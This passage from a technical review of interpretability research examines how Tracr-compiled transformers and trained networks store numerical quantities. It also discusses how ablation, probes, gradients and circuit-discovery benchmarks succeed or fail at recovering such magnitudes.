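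Resampling suits numerical variables best because it always inserts a value that the program can produce, but that value may equal the original. If a quarter of the letters are "x", swapping `is_x` between two random letters changes it only three times in eight. Resampling also has no effect on `one` or on the position, which are the same in all inputs of equal length, but zero ablation of `one` removes the constant that every MLP threshold depends on.

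### What remains when only the direction counts

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Along a single direction, all positive values have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, so counts of 1 and 5 look identical. A positive and a negative value have a similarity of −1, and the measure is undefined for a count of 0.

In the full stream, the other dimensions restore some of the difference, but unevenly. For example, a vector might have a 1 for the letter, a 1 for the position, a 1 in `one` and the count in a fourth dimension. The vectors for counts of 0 and 1 then have a cosine similarity of 0.87. For counts of 4 and 5 it is 0.997, although the two vectors are just as far apart.

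The problem is most serious for layers that write only a numerical variable. The averaging head in `frac_prevs` always writes along the same direction. If a faulty head wrote 0.9 at every position, its output would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the correct output wherever the correct share is above 0. Lindner and colleagues use cosine similarity to check, layer by layer, whether their compressed models still resemble the compiled originals. This check can reveal a difference when the similarity is low, but a high similarity is little evidence that a magnitude is right.

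Researchers lose information when they record only whether a feature is active. A count is active when it is at least 1. If a count has six equally frequent values, one of which is 0, it carries 2.58 bits of information, and the on/off reading keeps 0.65 bits. The reading keeps no information about the fraction 1/(1 + w), because the fraction is always above 0. A bracket balance can be negative, and a reading that counts only positive activations as "on" can't distinguish a negative balance from a balance of 0.

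*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applies an on/off reading to compiled models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. The method counts how many different features become positive for each attention-head component and uses the counts to predict which components belong to the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the task. The paper tests this on four programs with a maximum length of 6: reversing a list, sorting it, sorting it by frequency, and `frac_prevs`.

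The method reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 1 on all four, meaning it ranked every component in the circuit above every component outside it. `frac_prevs` contains two numerical variables, so the test included numerical encoding. But the method only had to find the heads that write something to the stream, and an on/off reading is enough for that, so the perfect score doesn't show that the features preserve the share of "x".

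### Single neurons and gradients

The hidden units of a Tracr MLP are especially misleading when a researcher studies them one at a time. For example, when the MLP that squares a count from 0 to 5 receives an input of 5, the step pair at the threshold of 0.5 has activations of 451 in unit a and 450 in unit b. W_2 subtracts b from a, so the pair adds 1 to the output.

| Units set to 0 | Output |
|---|---|
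| none | 25 |
| a | −426 |
| b | 475 |
| a and b | 24 |

Removing either unit alone produces an output far outside the range of 0 to 25, while removing both changes the result by 1. Mean ablation also produces an out-of-range output, since replacing b with its mean of 208 gives 267.

A researcher can also learn little from such numbers about which steps matter. The pair at 4.5 adds 9 to the output, nine times as much as the pair at 0.5. But its unit b has an activation of 50 and a weight of −9, so removing that unit raises the output by 450, the same amount as removing unit b of the other pair. To find out how much a step contributes, a researcher has to know which two units belong together and ablate both. In a compiled model, the researcher can match the units by their input weights, since the two units in a pair differ only in the weight on `one`.

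Another common method is to look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. All ten step units in this MLP respond most strongly to a count of 5, so the method would give them the same description even though they begin to respond at different counts.

A neuron's activation can track a variable closely without having any effect. In the test for a negative bracket balance, only one step pair affects the result. The pair with the lowest threshold, −0.9, has output weights of 0, but its activations are 91 and 90 at a balance of 0, and both rise and fall in proportion to the balance. A researcher looking for neurons correlated with the balance would find these two.

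Gradient-based attribution has a related weakness. To save time, it estimates the effect of changing an activation instead of rerunning the model with the change. The estimate is the change multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. This rate is 0 on the flat parts of a staircase, so for the squaring MLP, the method predicts that changing the count from 3 to 1 has no effect. The output actually falls from 9 to 1.

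Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path between the two values, which would give the right answer with enough sample points. But the path from 3 to 1 crosses two ramps that make up only 1% of its length, and ten evenly spaced points will usually miss both. Averages and weighted sums have no steps, so they don't cause this problem. In `frac_prevs`, a gradient gives the exact effect of `is_x` on the share.

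### Rotating the stream

Lindner and colleagues warn that Tracr places every feature on its own axis of the residual stream, which is unrealistic and makes compiled models easy to interpret just by looking at the activations. A tool could rely on this regularity and then fail on a trained network. They suggest rotating the basis as a simple fix and consider compression a more thorough one.

To rotate a model, a researcher multiplies all vectors in the residual stream by a rotation matrix and adjusts the weights to match. The model still computes the same outputs, but a single coordinate no longer corresponds to a variable. Suppose `is_x` is 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1/2 at some position. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates 1.06 and −0.35. If the researcher then sets the first coordinate to 0, `is_x` becomes 0.25 and `frac_prevs` becomes −0.25, which is impossible because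 a share can't be negative.

Rotation only affects tools that examine coordinates separately. Each variable still has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so linear regression recovers it as exactly as before. Yes/no probes and cosine similarity still fail in the same ways, because rotation preserves dot products and angles. Ablation works as before if the researcher applies it to the rotated direction.

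Rotating the stream leaves the hidden units of the MLPs unchanged, so step pairs remain just as easy to recognise from their activations. Rotating the hidden layer would change what the model computes, because ReLU treats each unit separately.

### Tests of circuit discovery

Most published tests on compiled models concern which components take part in a computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC to find them. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges connect heads and MLPs. Starting from the output, it ablates edges one at a time and deletes those whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges and the components they connect form the circuit.

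"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on two compiled programs, one that reverses its input and one that computes the proportion of "x" so far, which is the task of `frac_prevs`. With zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovered both circuits, which have 15 and 10 edges. The second program has numerical variables, but the test only checked which edges carry them, so ACDC could pass without any information on how the model stores the proportion.

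Miller and colleagues examined the same two programs and found that zero and resample ablation define different correct circuits. The search recovers a circuit perfectly when it uses the same ablation that defined the circuit. One would expect this from the weights, because the averaging head needs the positions to decide where to attend, so setting them to 0 breaks it. Resampling from an input of equal length inserts the same positions again, so the edge that carries them appears unnecessary.

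*Circuit Compositions* (2024) describes a neuron-level pruning method that recovered every neuron in the circuits of four compiled programs (copy, echo, reverse and swap) with no loss of performance. These programs edit strings, so their inputs and outputs are categorical, but they can still contain numerical variables. For example, a program that reverses its input usually has to count the letters first. When a program contains a numerical variable, the pruning method also has to keep both units of each step pair, which is easier if it evaluates them jointly.

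Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected in *InterpBench* that compiled models are too unlike trained ones for a fair test, because most of the compiled models' weights and activations are 0. They used compiled models as templates for training new ones. During training, they swapped a component's output between two inputs and trained the new model to change its answer in the same way as the template. They also trained it to keep its answer unchanged when the swapped component was outside the circuit. The resulting benchmark has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

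Their main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models, and only two of those have a numerical output: `frac_prevs` and the bracket balance. These two did much worse than the rest when Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit at once:

| Models | Accuracy, mean ablation | Accuracy, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 0% | 13% |
| bracket balance | 53% | 25% |
| the 14 categorical models | 63–100% | 53–100% |

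Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to how they score the outputs. A categorical answer, which is one-hot encoded, stays correct as long as the right value has the highest activation, but a number encoded by magnitude counts as wrong as soon as it changes by 0.05. For `frac_prevs` under mean ablation, accuracy rises to 29% with a tolerance of 0.1 and to 84% with 0.25, though 0.25 is generous for a share between 0 and 1. So the ablation mostly shifts the share by a moderate amount.

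The evaluation also compared discovery methods. ACDC performed better than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). It did not differ significantly from edge attribution with integrated gradients, which Gupta and colleagues ran with ten sample points. Edge attribution with ordinary gradients did badly, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their trained models. Only two of the 16 tasks were numerical, so these results are mainly about categorical programs.

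Many of the models that Gupta and colleagues added later have names that suggest numerical variables, but the benchmark lists them as classification tasks. Their programs square, cube or double each number, or take its sine. A compiled program of this kind looks up the result for a one-hot token without using activation magnitude. One of the additions with a numerical output is a version of `frac_prevs` for longer inputs.

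Even for the numerical tasks, the benchmark doesn't specify an encoding. Training matches whole heads and MLPs to their templates, so a trained model can store the share of "x" in any form that passes the swapping test. Gupta and colleagues suggest training at the level of subspaces in future, which would allow researchers to evaluate methods that search for variables and features.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to train a single neural network that finds circuits in models it was not trained on. They started from 30 more Tracr programs, but 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. On 16 held-out cases, their network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 for edges, compared with 0.926 for a variant that scored each edge without information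 from the others.

This test, too, can't detect how a model encodes a variable, because it only scores edges between components. It can't distinguish programs that compute different functions with the same components. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 84 existing models they considered because each had the same circuit as one of eight others. All the models use Tracr's architecture, which has no layer normalisation, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens to a magnitude when a network rescales its activations.

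Rotating the residual stream wouldn't change any of the component-level results. ACDC and the related methods replace the entire output of a head or MLP, so the axes along which that output lies don't matter. Their success can't have depended on Tracr's tidy axes, but for the same reason it provides no evidence about finding a numerical direction.

### Recovering and comparing whole programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover the program itself. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs of five to twelve lines, 26% of its translations were identical to the original. Another 47% used different code but gave the same outputs, so 73% were functionally correct.

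Numerical variables played only a small part in this test. The program generator used `Select`, `Aggregate`, `SelectorWidth`, `Map` and `SequenceMap`, but not `LinearSequenceMap`, Tracr's operation for weighted sums of numerical s-ops. Thurnherr and Riesen also discarded programs that average a non-categorical s-op over several positions, which excludes `frac_prevs` and the bracket balance. The only numerical variable certain to be in the dataset is the fraction 1/(1 + w) in programs that count.

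One of their examples shows a limit that no decompiler can overcome. The original program and the translation apply different functions to a count. One takes the absolute value, and the other keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with 0. Counts are never negative, so the two functions agree on every value in the value set, and both programs compile to the same weights.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, asked whether two models use the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates. They used Gupta and colleagues' training method to produce 100 models of different sizes for each program, all at least 96% accurate.

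The measure, congruity, depends on how well a linear function can translate the activations of one model into those of another. It is close to 1 if models with different programs are as similar as models with the same program, and close to 0 if the models of one program are easy to tell from those of the other. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between them and the other two programs, so the measure clearly separated the sorting programs from the others and also reflected the closer relationship among them.

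All six programs end in a yes/no answer, and Sun and Toneva describe RASP as a language that enforces categorical sequences. Numerical variables appeared in the test, if at all, only as intermediate counts, which the trained models didn't have to keep.

A test with both encodings would be harder for such a measure. A linear function can turn a one-hot count into a number without error, but it can't turn the number back into a one-hot vector without error. If a count has k equally frequent values, the best linear function of the number explains only 1/(k − 1) of the variance in the one-hot vectors, which is a fifth for six values. Two models could follow the same program step by step and still appear different because one stores its counts as magnitudes and the other as categories.

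## Whether trained networks store quantities this way

The programmer decides which variables a compiled model stores as magnitudes, so we can't learn from the model which encoding training would produce. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this question by using gradient descent to rearrange the residual stream of a compiled model. Other researchers have examined networks that learned to count, add or compare numbers entirely through training.

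### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled model's residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number d, using a trained matrix W. The compressed model multiplies by W when a layer writes to the stream and by Wᵀ when a layer reads from it. All layers share the same W, and all other weights stay frozen.

The training loss has two parts with equal weight. One compares the final outputs of the compressed and compiled models. The other adds up the squared differences between their outputs at every layer, which rewards the compressed model for following the original computation step by step. Each run had 300,000 training steps and took one to four hours on two CPU cores.

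W gives each original dimension m its own vector w_m in the smaller stream. If a layer writes the value c to dimension m, a later layer that reads dimension n receives c · (w_m · w_n). A numerical variable therefore keeps its exact value only if its vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the vectors of everything else in the stream. Suppose the vectors for `is_x` and `indices:3` had a dot product of 0.1. On the input x, a, c, x, the averaging head would read 1.1 instead of 1 at the last letter and return 0.525 instead of 0.5.

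For `frac_prevs`, 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14, but performance fell with fewer. In an 8-dimension version that Lindner and colleagues examined more closely, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions, although `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. W discarded the other three letters, which the program doesn't need, and stored the positions in superposition, meaning that their vectors overlap because there are more of them than free dimensions. This makes sense because an error in a magnitude directly affects the output, while the positions only have to produce the right attention pattern.

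However, the result for `frac_prevs` can't be evidence that gradient descent tends to produce magnitudes. A numerical variable has only one vector, so it remains a magnitude along one direction whatever W is. A one-hot variable has several vectors, and W can move them all onto one line. The experiment could therefore turn categories into magnitudes, but not magnitudes into categories.

This apparently happened with `sort_unique`, a program that sorts numbers by computing a target position for each. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to use a single magnitude. (Their sentence about the single dimension says "compiled",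 but the context requires "compressed".)

The switch from a one-hot vector to a magnitude is notable because the layer loss penalised it, although a magnitude also fits more easily in the narrow stream. The evidence comes from average layer outputs, not from an intervention on the variable. A single magnitude also can't be enough, because an attention head that reads only one direction can't pick out a middle position. The compressed model must combine it with something else, perhaps the fraction 1/(1 + w) that the counting head leaves in the stream. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a compressed model may no longer match its program, so the compiler's labels stop being an exact ground truth.

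### What layer normalisation does to a magnitude

Compiled and compressed models both lack layer normalisation, which most trained transformers apply before each layer reads the stream. For a vector x, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The mean and variance come from all the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. The division gives every vector about the same length, so a layer receives the vector's direction but not its length.

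A simplified version that scales every vector to length 1 shows the effect. Suppose a vector contains a 1 for the letter, a 1 for the position, a 1 in `one` and a count c. After scaling, the count's dimension holds c / √(3 + c²). If the vector also contains a second count of 5, it holds c / √(28 + c²):

| Count c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation after scaling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
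| The same with a second count of 5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The activations for large counts move close together, and the activation for a count of 3 also depends on a second, unrelated count. When that second count is present, a 3 has almost the same activation as a 1 does without it.

Tracr's MLPs would still switch at the right thresholds, because `one` shrinks by the same factor as the count, but the height of each step would shrink too. The square of 3 would come out as 2.6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and no fixed correction could repair both.

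Tracr's averages would also fail. In `frac_prevs`, the vector at an "x" is longer than the vector at another letter, because `is_x` adds a 1 to it. Scaling therefore shrinks the attention score of an "x" more than that of other letters. When the attending position does not hold an "x", the score of a selected letter falls from 100 to 28.9 for an "x" and to 33.3 for any other letter. After softmax, each "x" gets only about 1/87 of the weight of any other letter, so it contributes almost nothing to the average.

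The damage from normalisation depends on how much the vectors vary in length. If they are all about equally long beforehand, the division scales them by nearly the same factor, and the next layer's weights can compensate. The division doesn't change which of two magnitudes in the same vector is larger, because it scales both by the same positive factor.

### Letter frequencies in small trained transformers

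Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested whether trained transformers depend on this rescaling. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They replaced each layer normalisation with a linear operation that always scales by the same factor. They counted a replacement as successful if the model still made the same predictions at every position on at least 90% of inputs.

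The result depended on whether a model also worked on longer inputs, up to 150 tokens. Some models did on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and layer normalisation could be replaced in all of them. For 14 of 17 formal languages, a model worked on longer inputs, but five of those 14 models needed the real layer normalisation. In models that did not need it, an activation reaches the next layer multiplied by a roughly constant factor, so its size can carry information as it does in Tracr.

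Huang and colleagues also translated the models into programs in a variant of RASP and deleted every line that the predictions didn't need. This cut the program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter from 16,201,616 lines to three. In those lines, a head attends equally to all positions and averages their one-hot letters, and the letter with the largest average becomes the output. Averaging different one-hot vectors is an error in Tracr, but the trained model uses the result as a set of magnitudes, one for each letter's frequency. Ten single-layer versions of the model, trained from different random starting points, all produced the same program.

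The closest parallel to Tracr's bracket balance is a model that learned which characters may come next in a string of nested brackets with at most four levels. Here "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one. The extracted program again starts with an average, which gives the shares of BOS, "a" and "b" in the input so far. An MLP then allows an "a" if

share of a − share of b < 4 · share of BOS

It allows a "b" if the share of "a" is larger than that of "b", and it allows the string to end if the two are equal:

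| Input so far | BOS | a | b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a a | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | a, b |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| a a a a b | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | a, b |
| a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, end |

BOS occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit. Four open brackets always have four times the share of BOS, however long the input is. Tracr's counting head uses BOS the same way. All three rules compare magnitudes with each other, so they would give the same answers if every magnitude were scaled by the same factor.

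This is good evidence that training can produce magnitudes much like Tracr's. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head multiplies a fixed vector for each character by that character's share and adds the results to the stream. But each of these models learned a single artificial task, and the 90% criterion applies to the whole program instead of each magnitude separately. The program also varies with the task. For nesting limits of 2 and 12, the heads gave "a" and "b" unequal weights, which made the later steps more complicated.

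### Running counts in recurrent networks

A transformer can recompute such shares at every position because attention has access to all earlier tokens. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and has to carry everything it needs in a single state vector.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared the two designs on a counting task. The network receives between 1 and 20 tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens. To find a count inside a network, they trained a rotation of its activations that isolates a candidate variable. They then swapped this variable between two inputs and checked whether the network stopped where the new count required.

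The recurrent networks developed a count that rises during the first phase and falls during the second, and the response ends when it reaches 0. Grant and colleagues describe the count as graded because it behaves partly like a continuous quantity instead of a set of separate symbols. The isolated variable may span several dimensions, so the swaps don't show that it lies along one direction. Two-layer transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. They recalculated the total at each step by adding +1 for every first-phase token and −1 for every response token. Tracr's bracket program works similarly, except that it takes averages instead of sums.

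In a different task, recurrent networks used magnitude to store order. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. In the smallest networks, each symbol has one direction, and the size of the activation along it encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. If the sizes were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the sequence c, a, b would become

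1 · c + 0.1 · a + 0.01 · b

Csordás and colleagues describe a trained network that outputs the token with the largest activation, subtracts it, and continues with the next largest. They call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. Tracr represents a numerical variable as a direction and its value as the size of the activation along that direction. In the onion representation, tokens at different positions share the same directions and differ in size, so no linear subspace contains only the second token.

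To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token in the stored state by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the token's position. The network with 64 dimensions repeated the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time, while swapping linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 1% of the time. Using a separate subspace for each position worked 100% of the time with 1,024 dimensions, so the larger networks had learned a linear solution.

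A shortage of space probably explains the difference. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction at each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while the onion uses only 30. The GRUs in this experiment have no layer normalisation to rescale their states. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar representations, but didn't test this.

### A character count that follows a curve

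The most detailed evidence on counting in a large language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

A linear regression on the stream after an early layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. Regression succeeds on a compiled model with either encoding, so this result alone doesn't show which format the trained model uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The model thus stores the count as a position along a curve, using more dimensions than Tracr's numerical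 encoding but far fewer than the 150 a categorical encoding would need.

Two interventions confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Setting them to zero made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

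The model uses extra dimensions partly because it has to compare the count with the line width. With one direction for each, an attention head could only multiply the two numbers, so the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. With a curve, a head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger line width. This rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching count and width vectors from at most about 0.25 in the residual stream to close to 1. Tracr avoids having to compare numbers stored along single directions by requiring one-hot variables in selectors.

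The other reason is that a single direction limits precision. Either the activation for 150 has to be very large, or neighbouring counts have to be very close together. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it keeps only the angle of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees after normalisation. Even if 150 counts were spread evenly over this range, neighbours would be only 1.2 degrees apart. In the simplified example with three other activations of 1, the counts 149 and 150 are about 0.004 degrees apart.

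Single directions still help build the curve. Each important head in the first layer writes almost along one line, as a Tracr head does, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. Together, five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93.

Later in the model, the range of values is smaller and the geometry is simpler. There, the model compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. For values from 1 to 15, the two lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A Tracr program would do something similar by subtracting one magnitude from the other and testing the sign. On real text, the flat boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

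### Numbers that appear in the text

Unlike a count, a number written in a prompt reaches the model as a token, so the model doesn't have to compute it. Several studies have found that language models represent the size of such numbers, though not on Tracr's linear scale. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B. The R² was above 0.998 for artificial prompts that mixed decimal and scientific notation, but only 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers. The paper attributes part of the high score to probes overfitting to specific prompt formats.

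On a logarithmic scale, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 1 and 2. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models space numbers this way by measuring distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, differences between logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained only 14–32%. The logarithmic scale also fit better when the distances were ordinary ones, which take length into account. This matters because normalisation can make a linear scale look compressed when a researcher measures angles, as the table of counts above illustrates.

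These distances don't show that the model computes with the scale, so Cacioli shifted activations along a direction for logarithmic size while the model judged which of two quantities was larger. In early layers, the shift had 4.1 times the effect of a shift in a random direction. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The later layers may still use size in a way that a shift along one direction can't reveal.

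For addition, periodic patterns matter more than size. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first quantity is a magnitude along one direction, like a numerical variable in Tracr. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle, so 3, 13 and 23 share a point on the period-10 circle. The line and any one circle together form a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the full combination a helix.

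To find out which parts the model uses, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and inserted a reconstructed activation for the right one. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer:

| Inserted activation | Increase in the score |
|---|---|
| original, without reconstruction | 8.34 |
| line and circles | 7.21 |
| circles only | 6.83 |
| powers of a, from a to a⁹ | 3.09 |

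Adding the line to the circles improved the result by only 0.38. The powers of a, which include a itself, recovered little more than a third of the original effect. So these models contain a magnitude along one direction, but addition in GPT-J depends little on it. Circles suit addition because a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. Layer normalisation also distorts them little, since all points on a circle around the origin are equally far from it.

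The format also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether periodic patterns emerge.

The circles have less of an advantage in other calculations. When GPT-J divided a number by 5 and rounded down, the powers of a gave an increase of 4.55, the same as the line and circles together. A reconstruction from the nine directions of greatest variance gave 5.24. This reconstruction also did better than the line and circles when the model multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain structure that neither formula describes.
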